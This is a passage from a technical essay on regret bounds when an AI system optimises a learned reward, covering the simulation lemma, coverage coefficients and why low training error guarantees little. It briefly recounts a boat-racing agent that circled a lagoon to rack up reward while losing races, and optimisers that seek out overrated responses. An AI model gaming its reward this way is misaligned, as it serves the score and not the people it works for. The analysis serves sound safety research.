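- By the one-step argument, Q*(s, b) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2ε_Q. Taking b now and acting optimally afterwards would therefore cost at most 2ε_Q.
- The greedy policy may also act badly afterwards. From the next state onwards it loses at most L, and discounting reduces this to γL.

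The total loss from s is at most 2ε_Q + γL. This is true of every state, including the one where the loss is L, so L ≤ 2ε_Q + γL. Rearranging gives L ≤ 2ε_Q/(1 − γ).

Singh and Yee interpret the result as an expected loss at each step of about twice the approximation error. A small action-value error can therefore cause a large total loss over many steps. Suppose the system chooses at every step between a good action, worth 1, and a bad action, worth 0. With γ = 0.99, the good action has an action value of 100. The bad action has an action value of 99, because action values are calculated as if the system will act optimally from the next step on. If the system predicts 99.5 for both, each prediction is wrong by only 0.5, or half a percent of the range. But if it then chooses the bad action, it does so at every step and loses the entire 100. The bound is also 2 × 0.5/0.01 = 100, so no smaller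 bound holds for action-value errors in general.

No reward model with small errors would produce these predictions. An action value of 99.5 for both actions implies a reward of 99.5 − 0.99 × 99.5 = 0.995 for each, so the implied reward of the bad action is wrong by 0.995.

Which bound applies depends on what the learned score estimates. If labellers judge how much a reply helped at that step, the score is a reward, and the system should add it up over the conversation. If they judge how well things will go from then on, the score is closer to an action value. Singh and Yee's bound then applies to a system that picks the highest-scoring reply each time. To limit regret to 2 with γ = 0.99, the score would have to be accurate to within 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 100.

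### Why going through action values weakens the bound

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the direct argument gives a regret bound of 2. Converting the reward error into an action-value error first gives a much looser bound. The action values computed from the learned reward may be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ) = 1, so Singh and Yee's result gives a regret bound of 2 × 1/0.01 = 200, which is useless when the largest possible value is 100. Their bound for state values with misjudged rewards gives the same figure, since (2 × 0.99 × 1 + 2 × 0.01)/0.01 = 200.

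The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from allowing a new loss of 2ε_Q in every state. In the example of the two courses, the assistant loses 2 by committing to the worse one, and then it can't make another mistake because it has no choices left. The proof for action values still allows it to lose up to 2 more at every later step.

An action-value error is already a sum of reward errors from the current step onward. A reward error at step 50 contributes to the action-value error at that step and at each of the 50 steps before it. Adding up the action-value errors therefore counts the same reward error 51 times, though with different discounting. The direct proof counts each reward error only once along each policy's path.

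Agarwal and colleagues estimate action values from sampled data and apply Singh and Yee's lemma to the resulting policy. They likewise note that the lemma loses "an additional horizon factor". *Model approximation* (2024) makes a similar comparison for state values and suggests that it may be possible to tighten the bound on the policy's loss. The example with predictions of 99.5 shows that a tighter bound would have to use the fact that the errors came from a nearly correct reward, because errors of the same size from another source can cause the full loss that the current bound allows.

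Singh and Yee's result is still useful for a different part of the problem, which is checking how well the system maximises the learned reward. Nobody can measure the error in a predicted value directly without knowing the optimal values. But a developer can measure how far each prediction differs from the best one-step lookahead, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. If this difference is at most β everywhere, the loss is at most 2γβ/(1 − γ)², according to *Upper bounds on policy loss*. A developer who has only the learned reward can use this as the optimisation error η, so that

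regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + 2γβ/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, a β of 0.0001 adds 1.98 to the bound, almost as much as a reward error of 0.01. Reducing β to zero would show that the system had maximised the learned reward, but not whether the learned reward was right.

### Errors about how the world responds

These bounds on reward error all assume that the system is right about what its actions lead to. A single decision doesn't need this as a separate assumption, because U(x, y) averages over whatever follows the response, so a mistake about the consequences is already part of the reward error. Over many steps, the system may also have the wrong transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). A system trained in the real environment avoids this problem to the extent that its experience is representative, but one trained with simulated users may learn to please users who behave differently from real ones.

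The *simulation lemma* limits how far a policy's value in an approximate model can be from its value in the real world. Kearns and Singh proved the original version for systems that explore an unknown environment. It covers errors in both payoffs and transition probabilities, but the accuracy it requires becomes stricter with the square of the number of states. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a standard form that does not depend on the number of states. Suppose the reward error is at most ε, and the model puts at most a share p of the probability on the wrong next states at each step. Then, for every policy,

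|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)².

*Approximate Planning* also shows that the regret from planning in the approximate model is at most twice this, plus any optimisation error. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 adds 2 to the regret bound, while a misplaced probability of 0.001 adds 19.8. The transition term includes the square of 1/(1 − γ) because the model can be wrong at any of about 100 steps, and each error can leave the system in a state worth up to 100 less than expected.

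Lobel and Parr show that the standard form overstates the damage when γ is close to 1, because it can count more than the whole probability as misplaced. They replace it with

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

and prove that no smaller bound is possible. For ε = 0.01 and p = 0.01, the standard form gives 100, the whole range, and the new one gives about 50. Doubling that to bound regret still gives slightly more than 100, so even the best bound on value error yields no guarantee here.

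Comparing two worlds shows that the bound is tight. In one, the system earns a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, each step also carries a probability p of falling into a state where the reward is zero forever. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.001 and no reward error, the policy is worth 100 in the first world and about 91 in the second. An assistant whose model of the world omitted a one-in-a-thousand chance of irreversible harm per turn would therefore overrate its policy by about 9, even if it assigned the correct reward to every state and action.

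The simulation lemma allows for misplaced probability to fall on the worst possible state. If the model's predictions are only slightly off, and similar states have similar values, the loss may be much smaller. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. If this distance is at most d at every step, and the optimal value in the approximate model changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, *Model approximation* gives

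regret ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · (ε + γdK).

One example is a business that manages its stock using a wrong estimate of demand. The possible loss is proportional to the distance between the estimated and true distributions of demand. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) relates the loss to this distance for both discounted and long-run average costs. The approach suits quantities such as stock levels, where being wrong by one unit usually matters little. It is harder to apply to conversations, where changing two letters can reverse the advice, so the constant K in the bound would be very large.

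## Why low error on the training distribution guarantees nothing by itself

The 2ε bound requires a limit on the reward model's error on every response the system could send, and developers seldom have one. At best, they can estimate the average error on responses from some source, usually the one that supplied the training data. That average can be arbitrarily small while an optimiser loses nearly all the available welfare.

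### A rare set of overrated responses

Suppose the learned reward is exactly right for every response to a prompt except those in a small set S. The reward model scores every response in S at 1, but their true welfare is 0. In the ibuprofen example, S might contain responses that falsely claim the person's doctor has approved the combination. The best response outside S has a true welfare of 0.9. Let p be the probability that a response from the training distribution falls in S.

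The reward model's error is 1 on responses in S and 0 on all others, so its mean absolute error is p, the probability of S under the training distribution. The optimiser sends the response with the highest score, which is in S because no response outside S scores above 0.9. The person ends up with a welfare of 0 when they could have had 0.9.

| Probability of S in training, p | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Chance that a test on 100,000 responses includes one from S | Regret |
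|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 0.001 | about 10% | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The regret is the same in every row because p is how often the training source produces responses from S, and the optimiser always produces one. A developer who mistook the average error of one in a million for ε would expect a loss of at most 0.000002, but the actual loss would be 450,000 times larger. The true value of ε is 1, so the 2ε bound still holds, but it allows a loss of 2 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

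In the last row, the training source never produces anything from S, so every test on that source finds zero error. Ordinary extrapolation can still lead a reward model to give its highest score to responses unlike any in its data. Let t be the share of a reply that consists of reassurance. Suppose welfare is 1.8t while t is at most 0.5, because some reassurance helps people take in the advice. Beyond that point, reassurance leaves too little room for the warnings, and welfare falls steadily to 0 at t = 1. If every reply in the training data has t below 0.5, a straight line fits them perfectly but gives a score of 1.8 to a reply that is all reassurance. The optimiser sends that reply, and the person loses the 0.9 in welfare that a reply with t = 0.5 would have provided.

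Theorists often assume that the trained policy never produces anything to which the training distribution gives zero probability. Tang and colleagues make this assumption when they bound the error under the trained policy by the training error times a coverage coefficient.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing agent that earned reward by hitting targets along the course. On most routes the score tracked progress well enough, but the agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which gave it a high score while it lost every race. Everitt and colleagues consider assuming that observed and true reward differ by at most ε, but they reject the assumption because all their examples violate it. In those examples the observed reward is high where the true reward is low or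 zero.

### Why the optimiser finds the errors

An optimiser selects high-scoring responses, which favours those the reward model overrates. In the example where p is one in a million, the reward model overrates only one in a million responses from the training source, but it overrates every response that scores above 0.9.

Underrating S would do far less harm. If the reward model scored its responses at 0 when they were worth 1, the average error would still be p, but the optimiser would send a response worth 0.9 and the person would lose only 0.1.

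Selection has this effect even when the scores are right on average. Suppose two responses are each worth 0.5, and each is independently scored 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Both scores are unbiased, but the higher one is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.55, which is 0.05 more than the chosen response is worth. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows more generally that when people choose the option with the highest unbiased estimate, they should expect it to be worth less than that estimate.

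The reason is Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. If every score is unbiased,

E[max over y of Û(y)] ≥ max over y of E[Û(y)] = max over y of U(y).

The highest score is therefore, on average, at least as high as the welfare of the best response, and the response with that score can't have higher welfare than the best one. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same inequality to decisions that minimise an estimated objective, where the estimate is too low on average.

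This overestimate is a value error, and it causes regret only when the overrated response displaces a better one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws the same distinction for picking the best treatment from a randomised experiment. A limit of ε on every error would cap the overestimate, but a low average error does not, so an optimiser that can search more responses may find larger errors.

Low training error can fail to guarantee a good policy even when the optimiser does not simply pick the highest-scoring response. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while staying close to a reference policy. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response y by e^(Û(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A lower *temperature* β concentrates the policy more on high-scoring responses. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward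 Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself control the value of the resulting policy, because the exponential weights can amplify mild errors where the reward is large.

The amplification can set in quickly. Suppose S has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and every other response is worth 0.5 and has a score of 0.5. The weighting then multiplies the odds of a response from S by e^(0.5/β).

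| Temperature β | Factor by which the odds of S rise | Share of responses from S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | about 22,000 | 2% |
| 0.03 | about 17 million | 95% |

At a temperature of 0.10 the error does almost no harm, and a developer who tested the policy at that temperature might reasonably conclude that the reward model was safe to optimise. At 0.03, with the same reward model and the same average error, nearly every person receives a worthless response.

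### Why more test data does not help

A larger test that finds no errors lowers the upper limit on p, but not the limit on regret. If p is one in a million, a test needs about 3 million responses to have a 95% chance of including one from S. If a test of that size finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that p is at most about one in a million. But the regret is 0.9 whether p is one in a million or one in a billion. And if p is zero, no number of responses from the same source will reveal the error.

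A single response from the optimised policy would be far more informative than a larger test set, because it comes from a different distribution, in which every response is in S. Someone would still have to recognise that the response was bad. Retraining the reward model on it may remove that error, but the optimised policy will then produce whatever overrated responses remain.

If S is absent from the training data, the data fit equally well whether its responses are worth 0 or 1, so no analysis of the same data can determine which is true. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if nothing limits how observed reward may differ from true reward, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Their proof pairs each possible world with another that has the same observed rewards but reversed true rewards. A policy does equally well on observed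 reward in both worlds, so it can't do well on true reward in both.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests how far good results on held-out data can mislead. It studies decisions such as which city should receive which refugee family. Researchers fit a model of employment, choose the assignment that the model predicts will do best, and then use the same model to estimate the gain. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that report such gains, 53 evaluate the policy this way. Researchers who defend the practice say that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on held-out data, that the original assignments were random, that the model family is rich enough to contain the truth, or that they used one half of the data to choose the policy and the other half to evaluate it.

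Bastani and colleagues prove that the predicted gain can be spurious and arbitrarily large even when all four of these conditions hold. One cause is regularisation, which pulls a model's estimates towards zero to stop it fitting noise. The pull is strongest where data are sparse, so the resulting bias can be small on the historical data and large on the cases a new policy favours. Splitting the data does not remove the bias, because models fitted to the two halves share it. If the model family is too simple, the bias persists even with unlimited data.

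They also simulated a refugee-matching problem in which no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still predicted employment gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of the real problem. According to Bastani and colleagues, one of the teams behind those studies has since established its gains using estimates that do not rely on such a model. The policy in the simulation had no regret because no better assignment existed, but the same bias would cause regret if there were a better assignment and the model ranked it too low.

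The rare set can also consist of situations rather than responses. Suppose that, on all but one in a thousand training prompts, the reply that pleases the user is also the best one for them. An assistant that always gives the pleasing reply will lose at most 0.001 on average in training, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may well produce it. If the exceptional prompts later become common, the average loss could approach 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy can nearly maximise average value in training and still pursue the wrong goal after such a shift. A policy that nearly minimises the largest expected regret must avoid that failure.

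### When a small average error is enough

For a fixed training distribution that covers every response, driving the average error to zero does drive regret to zero. Take one prompt, and let μ(y) be the probability of response y in training. Suppose every response the system could send has a probability of at least d, and let ē be the mean absolute error. If ŷ is the response with the highest score and y* is a different response with the highest welfare, then both contribute to the average:

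ē ≥ μ(ŷ)|e(ŷ)| + μ(y*)|e(y*)| ≥ d(|e(ŷ)| + |e(y*)|).

Regret is at most e(ŷ) − e(y*), which can't exceed the sum in the last bracket. Therefore

regret ≤ ē/d.

If each of ten possible responses has a training probability of at least 0.05 and the mean absolute error is 0.002, regret is at most 0.04. The bound is tight. In the earlier tie between responses worth 0.55 and 0.45, if each has a training probability of 0.5, then ē is 0.05 and d is 0.5, so the bound equals the possible loss of 0.10.

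For root-mean-square error, the same argument bounds regret by √(2/d) times the error. When d is 0.01, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 limits regret to about 0.14, whereas a mean absolute error of 0.01 allows regret of 1. Squaring gives more weight to large errors on rare responses, so a low root-mean-square error is the stronger condition.

This bound does not conflict with the example of the rare set, because the two statements put their conditions in a different order:

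- Fix the training distribution first, with every response at probability d or more. For any regret the developer is willing to accept, some average error is small enough to guarantee it, namely d times that regret.
- Fix the average error first, at any level above zero. Some training distribution and reward model have that average error and still produce a regret of 0.9.

In the rare-set example, lowering p lowers the average error, but it also lowers d, which is at most p. Even when p is one in a million, ē/d is at least 1, so the bound permits the loss of 0.9. An average error therefore means little unless we compare it with the probability of the rarest response the optimiser could choose.

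This can happen even when the training distribution is uniform. Everitt and colleagues construct a problem with n states in which the agent can move to any state and stay there. The observed rewards are spread evenly from 1/n to 1, and only two of them are wrong. The state with the highest observed reward is really worth 1/n, and a state with the lowest is really worth 1. An agent that maximises observed reward stays in the state that looks best and loses 1 − 1/n at every step. With 1,000 equally likely states, the average error is about 0.002 and the regret is 0.999 per step. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can lose just as much, because it cannot learn which two rewards are wrong.

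#### Why the bound is useless for language models

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) can produce 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different responses of 100 tokens. Since their probabilities sum to at most 1, at least one of these responses has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would require an average error below 10⁻⁴⁷¹. A test that found no large errors in a million responses could only show that such errors occur in fewer than about three responses in a million.

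In practice d will be smaller still, because a language model spreads its probability very unevenly. Developers often stop it from choosing unlikely tokens, which gives most sequences a probability of exactly zero. If responses have no maximum length, there are infinitely many of them and no positive d exists. The guarantee then fails even for a fixed distribution that gives every response some probability. Suppose the k-th response has probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the k-th in a series of reward models is wrong only about that response, which it scores at 1 when its welfare is 0. The average error falls towards zero along the series, but if the best response has welfare 0.9, each reward model causes a regret of 0.9.

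Most of the 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences are gibberish, but the optimiser searches over whatever it can produce, so excluding gibberish requires either a filter or an assurance that the reward model scores it low. A developer could also sort responses into kinds and assume that the error is the same for every response within a kind. With 1,000 kinds, each with a training probability of at least 0.0001, an average error of 0.00001 would limit regret to 0.1. This bound might be useful in practice, but the assumption fails if any kind includes both sound advice and a nearly identical response that advises the opposite.

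### A failure with four actions

A common assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of known features. Developers can then use data about some responses to estimate rewards for responses they haven't seen. Zhu and colleagues show that this assumption is not enough to guarantee low regret, using an example with only four actions and exactly linear rewards.

Each action has three features. Its reward is found by multiplying each feature by its parameter (θ₁, θ₂ or θ₃) and adding the results. The true parameters are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The third feature is zero for every action, so θ₃ never affects a reward. θ₃ is included to make the parameters sum to zero, as the set-up requires.

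| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one misleading label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The best action is a₄, but none of the n comparisons in the data include it. In n − 1 of them, a labeller compares a₁ with a₂, and in the remaining one, a₂ with a₃. The labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the developer fits the parameters by maximum likelihood.

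1. The features of a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second position, so comparisons between them carry information only about θ₂. With many such comparisons, the estimate of θ₂ approaches the correct value of 0.1.
2. Everything the data reveal about θ₁ comes from the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. The true reward of a₂ is lower by 1, but the labeller still prefers it with probability σ(−1), or about 27%.
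3. If the labeller does prefer a₂, the likelihood rises as θ₁ rises, with no other comparison to hold it back. The fit makes θ₁ as large as the set-up allows. Zhu and colleagues require the squares of the three parameters to sum to at most 4, and for large n this puts θ₁ at about 1.36 instead of −1.
4. The fitted reward of a₁ exceeds that of a₄ by exactly θ₁, and the fitted reward of a₂ exceeds that of a₃ by the same amount. With θ₁ positive, the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂. Either is worse than a₄ by at least 1, on a scale where the best and worst actions differ by 1.1.

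For n above 500, Zhu and colleagues multiply the probability of the misleading label (more than 0.26), the probability that the other comparisons divide roughly as expected (at least 0.5), and the loss of 1 to get an expected regret of more than 0.1. This is an underestimate for large n, because the other comparisons then almost certainly divide as expected and the expected regret approaches 0.27.

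The data-weighted error, which Zhu and colleagues prove shrinks as comparisons accumulate, does so here too. Its square is

(1 − 1/n)(error in θ₂)² + (1/n)(error in θ₁)².

After the misleading label, θ₁ is wrong by about 2.36. With a million comparisons, θ₁ has a weight of one in a million, so this adds only about 0.000006 to the weighted squared error. But the greedy policy's choice between a₁ and a₄ depends entirely on θ₁.

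Zhu and colleagues state the theorem as if the sampling distribution were the same for every n, but their construction changes the mix as n grows, so that comparisons of a₂ with a₃ always make up 1/n of the total. The failure would disappear if that share were fixed. At 1%, for example, 10,000 comparisons would include about 100 of that pair, and the chance that labellers preferred a₂ in at least half of them would be about one in a million. The theorem therefore means that no single number of comparisons is enough for every sampling mix. For any fixed mix that includes both pairs, enough comparisons will lead the greedy policy to a₄. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a pessimistic version of the method avoids the failure.

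A fixed mix gives no protection if the labellers do not behave as the model assumes. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three actions and labellers who always correctly prefer a₃ to a₂ and a₂ to a₁. They compare a₁ with a₂ far more often than a₂ with a₃, and never compare a₁ with a₃. The developer assumes the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and requires the fitted rewards to sum to zero and their squares to sum to at most 1.

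If labellers always agree on a pair, the Bradley–Terry model implies an unlimited reward gap between the two actions. Fitting therefore pushes both gaps wider, but they have to share a limited range of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if the first pair is more than about 40 times as common as the second, the fitted model scores a₂ above a₃. With a split of 98% to 2%, for example, the fitted rewards are about −0.73 for a₁, 0.68 for a₂ and 0.05 for a₃. On new comparisons in the same proportions, this reward model predicts the labeller's choice 98% of the time. It gets the other 2% wrong, and those are the only comparisons that involve the best action, a₃.

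More comparisons in the same proportions would produce the same fit. The pessimistic method also picks a₂, because a₃ has less data and so incurs the larger penalty. Kim and colleagues instead look for any reward that agrees with every recorded preference, which leads to a₃ once the data include one comparison of a₂ with a₃.

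## Bounds that account for the shift from training data to the policy

A low average error on training data can still support a guarantee if the policy does not produce any outcome much more often than the training source does. Theorists call this condition *coverage*. Under coverage, a developer needs to limit only the average error on the training data and how far the policy has moved from that data, rather than the error on every response.

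### Converting a training error into an error under the policy

Let μ(x, y) be the probability of an outcome in training, and let d_π(x, y) be its probability when policy π answers the prompts that the system meets. Their ratio, w = d_π/μ, is how many times more often the policy produces the outcome. Multiplying each training outcome by its ratio turns an average over the training data into an average under the policy:

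E_π[|e|] = E_μ[w·|e|].

If no ratio exceeds C∞, replacing w by C∞ gives

E_π[|e|] ≤ C∞ · E_μ[|e|].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives another correction. It implies that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

E_μ[w·|e|] ≤ √E_μ[w²] · √E_μ[e²].

The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the training data. Since w averages 1 there, expanding the square gives E_μ[w²] = 1 + χ². Writing ε_rms for the root-mean-square training error,

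E_π[|e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²) · ε_rms.

For example, if ε_rms is 0.02 and 1 + χ² is 400, the average error under the policy is at most 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

Suppose a policy draws every response from a group that makes up 1/400 of the training distribution, and keeps the proportions within the group. Each response in the group is then 400 times as likely under the policy as in training, so the mean squared ratio over the training distribution and the maximum ratio, C∞, are both 400. If the reward model is wrong by 0.4 throughout the group and right everywhere else, its root-mean-square error in training is 0.4/√400 = 0.02, and its mean absolute error is 0.4/400 = 0.001. Multiplying the first by √400 and the second by 400 gives 0.4 in both cases. This is the actual error under the policy, so neither bound can be improved without further assumptions.

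The quantity 1 + χ² is also the average ratio over the outcomes the policy produces, so it never exceeds C∞ and may be far smaller. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred and barely changes the rest. Then C∞ is 10,000, but 1 + χ² is about 101. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that policies built from exponential weights can have an exponentially large C∞ while their average ratio stays modest.

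If a policy draws only from the rare set S from earlier, in the same proportions as the training data, both coefficients are 1/p. Either bound then turns the small training error back into the full error of 1. If p is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

For language models, the coverage coefficient 1 + χ² multiplies over the tokens of a response. If it is 1.02 for each next token, whatever came before, it is about 52 for a response of 200 tokens, which multiplies ε_rms by about 7. At 1.05 per token, ε_rms is multiplied by about 131. If a policy always gives the same response, its coefficient is one over that response's training probability. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference policy, ε_rms is multiplied by about 10¹⁵, which makes the bound vacuous for any realistic training error.

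Readers who take a coefficient from one paper and a theorem from another can easily go wrong, because the definitions differ. Huang and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of χ², and Tang and colleagues take the square root before calling the result a coverage coefficient. For the policy with an average ratio of 400, the figures are:

| Convention | χ² divergence | Coverage coefficient | Multiplier for ε_rms |
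|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 399 | 20 | 20 |
| Huang and colleagues | 199.5 | 400 | √400 = 20 |

Below, C is the average ratio, 1 + χ² with no factor of ½, and so matches the coefficient of Huang and colleagues.

### Why regret needs coverage of two policies

Tang and colleagues apply the Cauchy–Schwarz correction to one trained policy, which limits that policy's value error to √C · ε_rms. Low value error does not imply low regret, even when the training data cover the chosen policy well. For example, if ε_rms = 0.02, a policy identical to the reference policy has C = 1 and a value error of at most 0.02. But if the reference policy almost never sends a good response, the person still loses most of the available welfare.

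A regret bound also has to limit how far the learned reward underrates the comparator. The three-condition argument adds that error to the overrating of the chosen policy and the optimisation error η. Applying the correction to each policy gives

regret ≤ (√C_π̂ + √C_π*) · ε_rms + η.

If ε_rms is 0.02, the chosen policy has C = 400, and the comparator has C = 25, then an exact maximiser's regret is at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the comparator produces an output that never occurs in training, its coefficient is infinite and so is the bound, however well the data cover the chosen policy.

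Combining the policies before using Cauchy–Schwarz gives a tighter result:

regret ≤ ε_rms · √( Σ (d_π̂ − d_π*)² / μ ) + η,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum is at most C_π̂ + C_π*, so the bound in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.41. Outcomes that both policies produce equally often contribute nothing. Nor do errors that are the same for every response to a prompt, so an analyst may subtract each prompt's average error before calculating ε_rms.

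The bound is exact for the earlier tie between responses worth 0.55 and 0.45 if each has a training probability of 0.5. The sum is then 4 and ε_rms is 0.05, so the bound equals the possible loss of 0.10.

Coverage is easier to establish for a known comparator than for the best policy. Suppose people wrote 10% of the training responses to each kind of prompt, and the comparator answers as those people would. Each response is then at most ten times as common under the comparator as in the data, so C_π* is at most 10. The comparator therefore adds at most √10 × 0.02, or about 0.063, to the bound on regret relative to those people.

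### What no algorithm can avoid

A better way of choosing responses would not remove the factor of √C. Suppose the possible responses to a prompt fall into 400 groups, each with probability 1/400 under the reference policy, and the reward model scores all of them at 0.5. One group has a true value of 0.9 and the others 0.5, so ε_rms is 0.02. A comparator that always draws from the good group has C = 400 and a value of 0.9.

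An algorithm cannot identify the good group from the scores. Every algorithm must give some group a probability of at most 1/400. If that group is the good one, the algorithm's value is at most 0.501 and its regret is at least 0.399, which is nearly √C · ε_rms = 0.4.

Huang and colleagues prove a similar limit for any reference policy, even one whose responses do not divide into equal groups. They fix a prompt, a reference policy and an error ε_rms measured on that policy's responses, then choose any number C between 16 and the largest coefficient that some policy could have. For every algorithm, there is a true reward, a learned reward with an error of at most ε_rms, and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C, for which

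regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε_rms²).

With C = 400 and ε_rms = 0.02, this is 0.1. In the proof, the learned reward is zero for every response and so provides no information. What happens next depends on how far the algorithm's policy has moved from the reference policy:

- If the algorithm's coefficient is above C/8, some true reward within the permitted error is low where the algorithm has moved. The algorithm then does worse than the reference policy, which serves as the comparator.
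- If the coefficient is C/8 or less, there is a comparator with a coefficient between C/2 and C, and some true reward is high where that comparator goes and the algorithm does not.

An algorithm can therefore lose by moving too far or by staying too close. The requirement that C be at least 16 comes from the first case, where the squared loss is at least (C/8 − 1)·ε_rms². When C ≥ 16, this is at least (C/16)·ε_rms², and taking the square root gives the factor of ¼.

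The proof lets the true reward take any real value. If welfare is limited to a scale from 0 to 1, the result can't hold where its right-hand side exceeds 1. The example with 400 groups shows that the dependence on √C also occurs on this scale, as long as the errors fit within it.

The theorem also concerns the worst true reward consistent with the measured error, and an actual reward model's errors may be less harmful. For one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues found that a reward model scored its top-rated correct answer above every incorrect answer they sampled, so picking the highest-scoring answer was safe despite any error in the model. They acknowledge that their assumptions may sometimes be too pessimistic.

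The lower bound depends only on the comparator's coverage, but the upper bound for a greedy policy also depends on the chosen policy's coverage. Methods that restrain the optimiser can nearly close this gap.

### Shifts in prompts and shifts in responses

A policy may face outcomes unlike those in training because users ask different questions or because it answers the same questions differently. Tang and colleagues separate these causes. In the notation used here, they show that

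C ≤ C_prompt · C_policy.

C_prompt is the squared ratio of prompt probabilities, averaged over the prompts that labellers saw. C_policy is the coefficient for the responses to a single prompt, taken at the prompt where it is largest.

Suppose medical questions are 1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of the prompts the system receives. Then C_prompt is 0.10²/0.01 + 0.90²/0.99, or about 1.8. If C_policy is 400, C is at most about 727, and a training error of 0.02 could become 0.54 instead of 0.4. Labelling more medical questions would remove the extra 0.14 but not the increase caused by the changed responses.

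Using the worst prompt can greatly overstate the shift. Suppose the prompts have not changed, and the coefficient for responses is 400 on 1% of them and 4 on the rest. The product formula gives C = 400, but the actual value is the average, about 8. The multiplier for ε_rms is then 2.8 instead of 20. A developer who can estimate the coefficient for each prompt can therefore get a much tighter bound by averaging the estimates.

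If labellers never saw some kind of prompt, C_prompt is infinite, but the possible harm may still be small. Regret on any prompt lies between 0 and 1, so if 5% of prompts are of a new kind, they add at most 0.05 to the average. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. When the distribution of prompts changes, a fixed policy's average reward changes by at most the range of the reward times the *total variation distance*, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

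They also show that training reward alone cannot determine how a policy will perform on new prompts. Two policies can behave identically on every format used in training, while only one follows instructions in an unseen format. Both earn the highest possible training reward, but their expected rewards on new prompts can differ by the full range of the reward times the share of those prompts in the unseen format. In their tests on models that answer questions about images, accuracy after standard reinforcement learning was about 3% lower when the prompt template changed. The rewards in these tests came from checking answers against known solutions, so the problem can arise without a learned reward.

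Total variation is of little use when the responses themselves change. A policy that draws only from a group of responses with a training probability of 1/400 has a total variation distance of 0.9975 from the reference policy, so the bound allows nearly any loss.

### Coverage over many steps

Where actions affect later situations, the relevant distribution is over states and actions. A policy's *occupancy measure* gives each pair a probability according to how often the policy reaches it, with later visits counting for less:

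d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A policy's value is its average reward under this distribution divided by 1 − γ, so the same argument gives

regret ≤ (√C_π̂ + √C_π*) · ε_rms / (1 − γ) + η,

with each C now comparing an occupancy measure with the data. With γ = 0.99 and coefficients of 400 and 25, a training error of 0.02 permits a loss of 50 out of a possible 100.

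A small change in behaviour at each step can lead to states that rarely appear in the data. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) gives an example in which the policy that collected the data always has some chance of going left, while the policy of interest always goes right. A data-collecting policy that goes right half the time makes 20 right turns in a row only about once in a million attempts. The number of recorded attempts needed to learn about the policy that always goes right grows exponentially with the number of turns.

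The coefficient depends on whether different paths lead back to the same states. If going left and going right always led to the same next state, the data would contain every state on the route, and no ratio would exceed 2, however long the route was. A conversation is closer to the unfavourable case, because its state is the whole transcript and two different transcripts never merge. An analyst can reduce the coefficient by treating similar transcripts as one state, but only if the reward and what follows are the same for all of them.

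Reinforcement-learning theorists call such numbers *concentrability coefficients*. According to *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021), Munos introduced the first version in 2003, based on the density of the transition probabilities, and in 2005 introduced another based on a discounted average over future states. These coefficients cover the states that any policy could reach. This is a strong requirement, but the algorithms under study go through a series of policies, and each new policy visits different states.

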